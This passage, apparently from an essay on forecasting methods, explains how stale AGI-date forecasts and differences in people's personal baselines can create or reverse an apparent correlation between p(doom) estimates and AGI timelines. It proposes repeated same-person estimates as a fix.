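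Errors that differ between groups can do more than shrink a correlation. For example, a compilation might include four company leaders with low p(doom) figures and four safety researchers with high ones, with dates and risks unrelated within each group. The leaders restate their dates at every product launch, but the compiler uses the researchers' dates from 2023, when they expected AGI ten years later than they do now.

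| | Leaders' dates | Researchers' dates | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both groups currently agree on dates | 2028–2031 | 2028–2031 | 0 |
| The same, with researchers' old dates | 2028–2031 | 2038–2041 | +0.76 |
| Researchers currently expect AGI sooner | 2031–2034 | 2027–2030 | −0.76 |
| The same, with researchers' old dates | 2031–2034 | 2037–2040 | +0.76 |

Old dates create a strong correlation where none exists in the second row and reverse a real one in the last row. Adding more people would not help, because a list of 800 would have the same error.

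The real lists could be distorted in either direction. FutureSearch finds that most famous people in AI make no specific predictions, and those who do seldom update them. Kokotajlo and Lifland, by contrast, aim to publish new forecasts every quarter, so a compiler can have current figures for some worried researchers and old ones for almost everyone else.

Updating the dates in two of the nine pairs used earlier lowers the correlation from +0.62 to +0.45. Patel reports that Kokotajlo now expects superintelligence in 2027. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028, which suggests a median in 2028. Their old dates were 2035 and 2031, respectively. The milestones are not quite the same, and the new pairs combine current dates with p(doom) figures from 2025, before the November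 updates.

An old estimate can mislead readers even if the speaker would still give the same number. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio put his p(doom) at 20% within ten years, which meant by 2033. If he gave the same estimate today, it would cover the period to 2036, but the two estimates would look identical in a list.

### Following one person over time

Repeated same-source pairs avoid many of these problems, because both figures have the same date every time. They also remove differences between people that have nothing to do with AGI dates. Suppose that at any moment

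p(doom) = personal baseline + *b* × AGI date + everything else

The baseline includes the person's definition of doom, general gloominess and usual sources of opinion. When one person gives two pairs, subtracting the first from the second removes the baseline, provided that it hasn't changed:

change in p(doom) = *b* × change in AGI date + change in everything else

If someone's AGI date moves from 2035 to 2029 and their p(doom) rises from 20% to 26%, *b* is −1 percentage point per year of delay, assuming nothing else has changed. Stephen McAleese's model of safety research has the same rate. If a hundred people each give only one date and one p(doom), any relationship between the two could come from differences in their baselines. For example, one circle might expect AGI sooner and also define doom more broadly.

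Comparing one person's estimates over time can still mislead. The METR report could have made a reader both expect AGI sooner and worry more, without the first causing the second. Robins also changed his method between his two estimates. Rounding can hide small changes too. Scott Alexander thinks his true p(doom) is a few points above 20% if there is no pause in AI development and a few points below if he allows for one. *My AI Opinions* gives 20% for both because people "get mad if you offer excessively specific probabilities".

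A useful record would therefore need several pairs of p(doom) and AGI date from each person, with the same definitions each time and a short explanation of every change. Kokotajlo and Lifland already do this for dates. If they added a conditional and an unconditional p(doom) to each quarterly update, readers would have four pairs a year from each of them and could see whether p(doom) rose when the dates moved earlier and fell when they moved later.
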